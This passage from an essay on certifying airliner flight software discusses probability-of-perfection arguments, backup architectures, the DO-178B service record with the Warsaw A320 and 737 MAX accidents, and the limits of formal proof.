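This makes the airliner requirement look less hopeless. In the earlier example, a fleet flying 75 million hours with a failure rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour had a 7% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. An engineer who is 93% sure that the program has no catastrophic fault can give the fleet the same odds without estimating a failure rate. But that leaves a 7% chance that the program does have such a fault, which could cause an accident in the first week.

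Operating experience helps with this. In the example with p at 90%, after 1,000 flights without a failure the chance that the program is fault-free rises to 0.9 ÷ 0.937, or about 96%. Nobody knows the real value of q, so Rushby and colleagues use the value that gives the worst prediction. For the next 1,000 flights, the worst case is a fault that shows up about once in 1,400 flights. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably not appear in the next 1,000 flights. Even then, the program has a 97.4% chance of completing those flights without failing. For the next 10,000 flights, the same method gives 92.7%.

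An airliner type may eventually make between 100 million and a billion flights, but test pilots might make only about 1,000 before certification. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are in service. If nothing goes wrong, those early passenger flights become evidence that supports the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

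The weak point is p. The 2014 paper proposes experiments to estimate it but reports no results. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a flawed requirement. The resulting figure would still be an opinion, but people could compare it with experience.

The same idea also recovers some of the promised benefit of design diversity. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* considers a complicated main program with a very simple backup that can put the system into a safe state. Two ordinary programs may fail together because the same input is difficult for both, but whether the backup is perfect does not vary with the input. The chance that the main program and the backup both fail on a demand is therefore no greater than the main program's probability of failure multiplied by the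 probability that the backup is imperfect.

An assessor's doubts about the two programs may still be linked, for example because the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. The chapter gives such common causes a probability of 10^-5, taken from a limit on claims in the British nuclear industry, and sets the other two figures at 10^-3 each:

10^-5 + (1 - 10^-5) × 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5.

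Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common causes, so further testing of the main program would hardly reduce it.

### The service record

The best evidence for the certifiers is the accident record since 1992. Daniels and Tudor, writing when about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, report that no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor implemented its requirements incorrectly. They conclude that nearly 30 years of experience have shown the guidelines to be sufficient, and that the situation is better than the 1993 paper suggested.

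The words "implement its requirements correctly" exclude several accidents. On 14 September 1993, people died when a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in a storm and ran off the end of a waterlogged runway. The control logic kept the brakes, reverse thrust and lift-reducing panels from operating in flight by requiring signs that the aircraft was on the ground, such as weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down fast and gently on standing water, and these systems stayed off for up to nine seconds. According to the Risks Digest's *Volume 15, Issue 30* (1993), the weight threshold was 12 tonnes, and Lufthansa was discussing with Airbus whether to reduce it to two.

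The Airbus software may have done exactly what its specification required. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin wrote in the Risks Digest that Airbus could keep calling it correct only if the company did not count the specification as part of the software. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software followed its requirements and pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Most of that aircraft's flight controls are conventional, so the crashes are not part of the fly-by-wire record, but they belong in any account of safety-critical software because mistakes in requirements can kill passengers just as mistakes in code can.

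Even a flight record with no failures would be too short to confirm a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. Aircraft of the A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. If none of them had suffered a catastrophic software failure, the usual calculation would put the failure rate below one in 13 million flights with 99% confidence. At about two hours a flight, that upper limit is roughly 40 times the permitted hourly rate. The calculation also assumes that all those flights used the same unchanged program.

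The service record is probably more useful as evidence about the development method. Suppose 100 programs developed to the guidelines had each served for decades without a catastrophic failure. If those programs were free of relevant faults, the rule for judging a method by its past successes would give the next program a probability of perfection of 101/102, or about 99%. Rushby and colleagues suggest estimating p partly from such counts. A program that has not failed may still contain a fault, so 99% would be too high. But the service record can support this kind of argument, which people could not have made in 1992.

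European regulators have not always treated the guidelines as sufficient. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told a meeting it would not rely on good development practice alone to prevent a total loss of flight controls. American regulators took a different view, and the two sides were trying to agree. Companies were also pressing for permission to use off-the-shelf and open-source software in aircraft based on its service history. The statistical objections matter a good deal for such software, because a program's good record in an office may be little evidence of how it will perform in a cockpit.

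### Advances in formal proof

Formal proof has changed more than statistical testing since 1993. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in an Amazon database that extensive reviews and testing had missed, and quotes Amazon engineers who say that formal methods find design bugs that no other technique they know of can find. Airbus has used CompCert, a compiler whose developers proved that it preserves a program's meaning when translating source code into machine instructions. Using CompCert reduced the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%.

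Proof also takes less work than it used to. In a 2018 trial that Daniels and Tudor describe, three people each used a different method to look for 48 errors planted in car software. All three found all 48, but the one using a formal tool was 60 to 80% faster and found a 49th that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes the tool, so an independent repetition would be welcome.

Such proofs do not produce failure rates. Suppose engineers prove that a flight-control program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it does not give a number of failures per hour. The program could still calculate the wrong rudder angle, or crash with a memory error on a larger input.

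A specification may be wrong, and Johnson and Butler had pointed out that the program that checks a proof may also contain a fault. A proof therefore raises the probability of perfection for one property, by an amount that depends on how often these errors occur. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was counting them. Engineers now use formal methods more widely, so someone could start by recording how many proved properties later turn out to be false.
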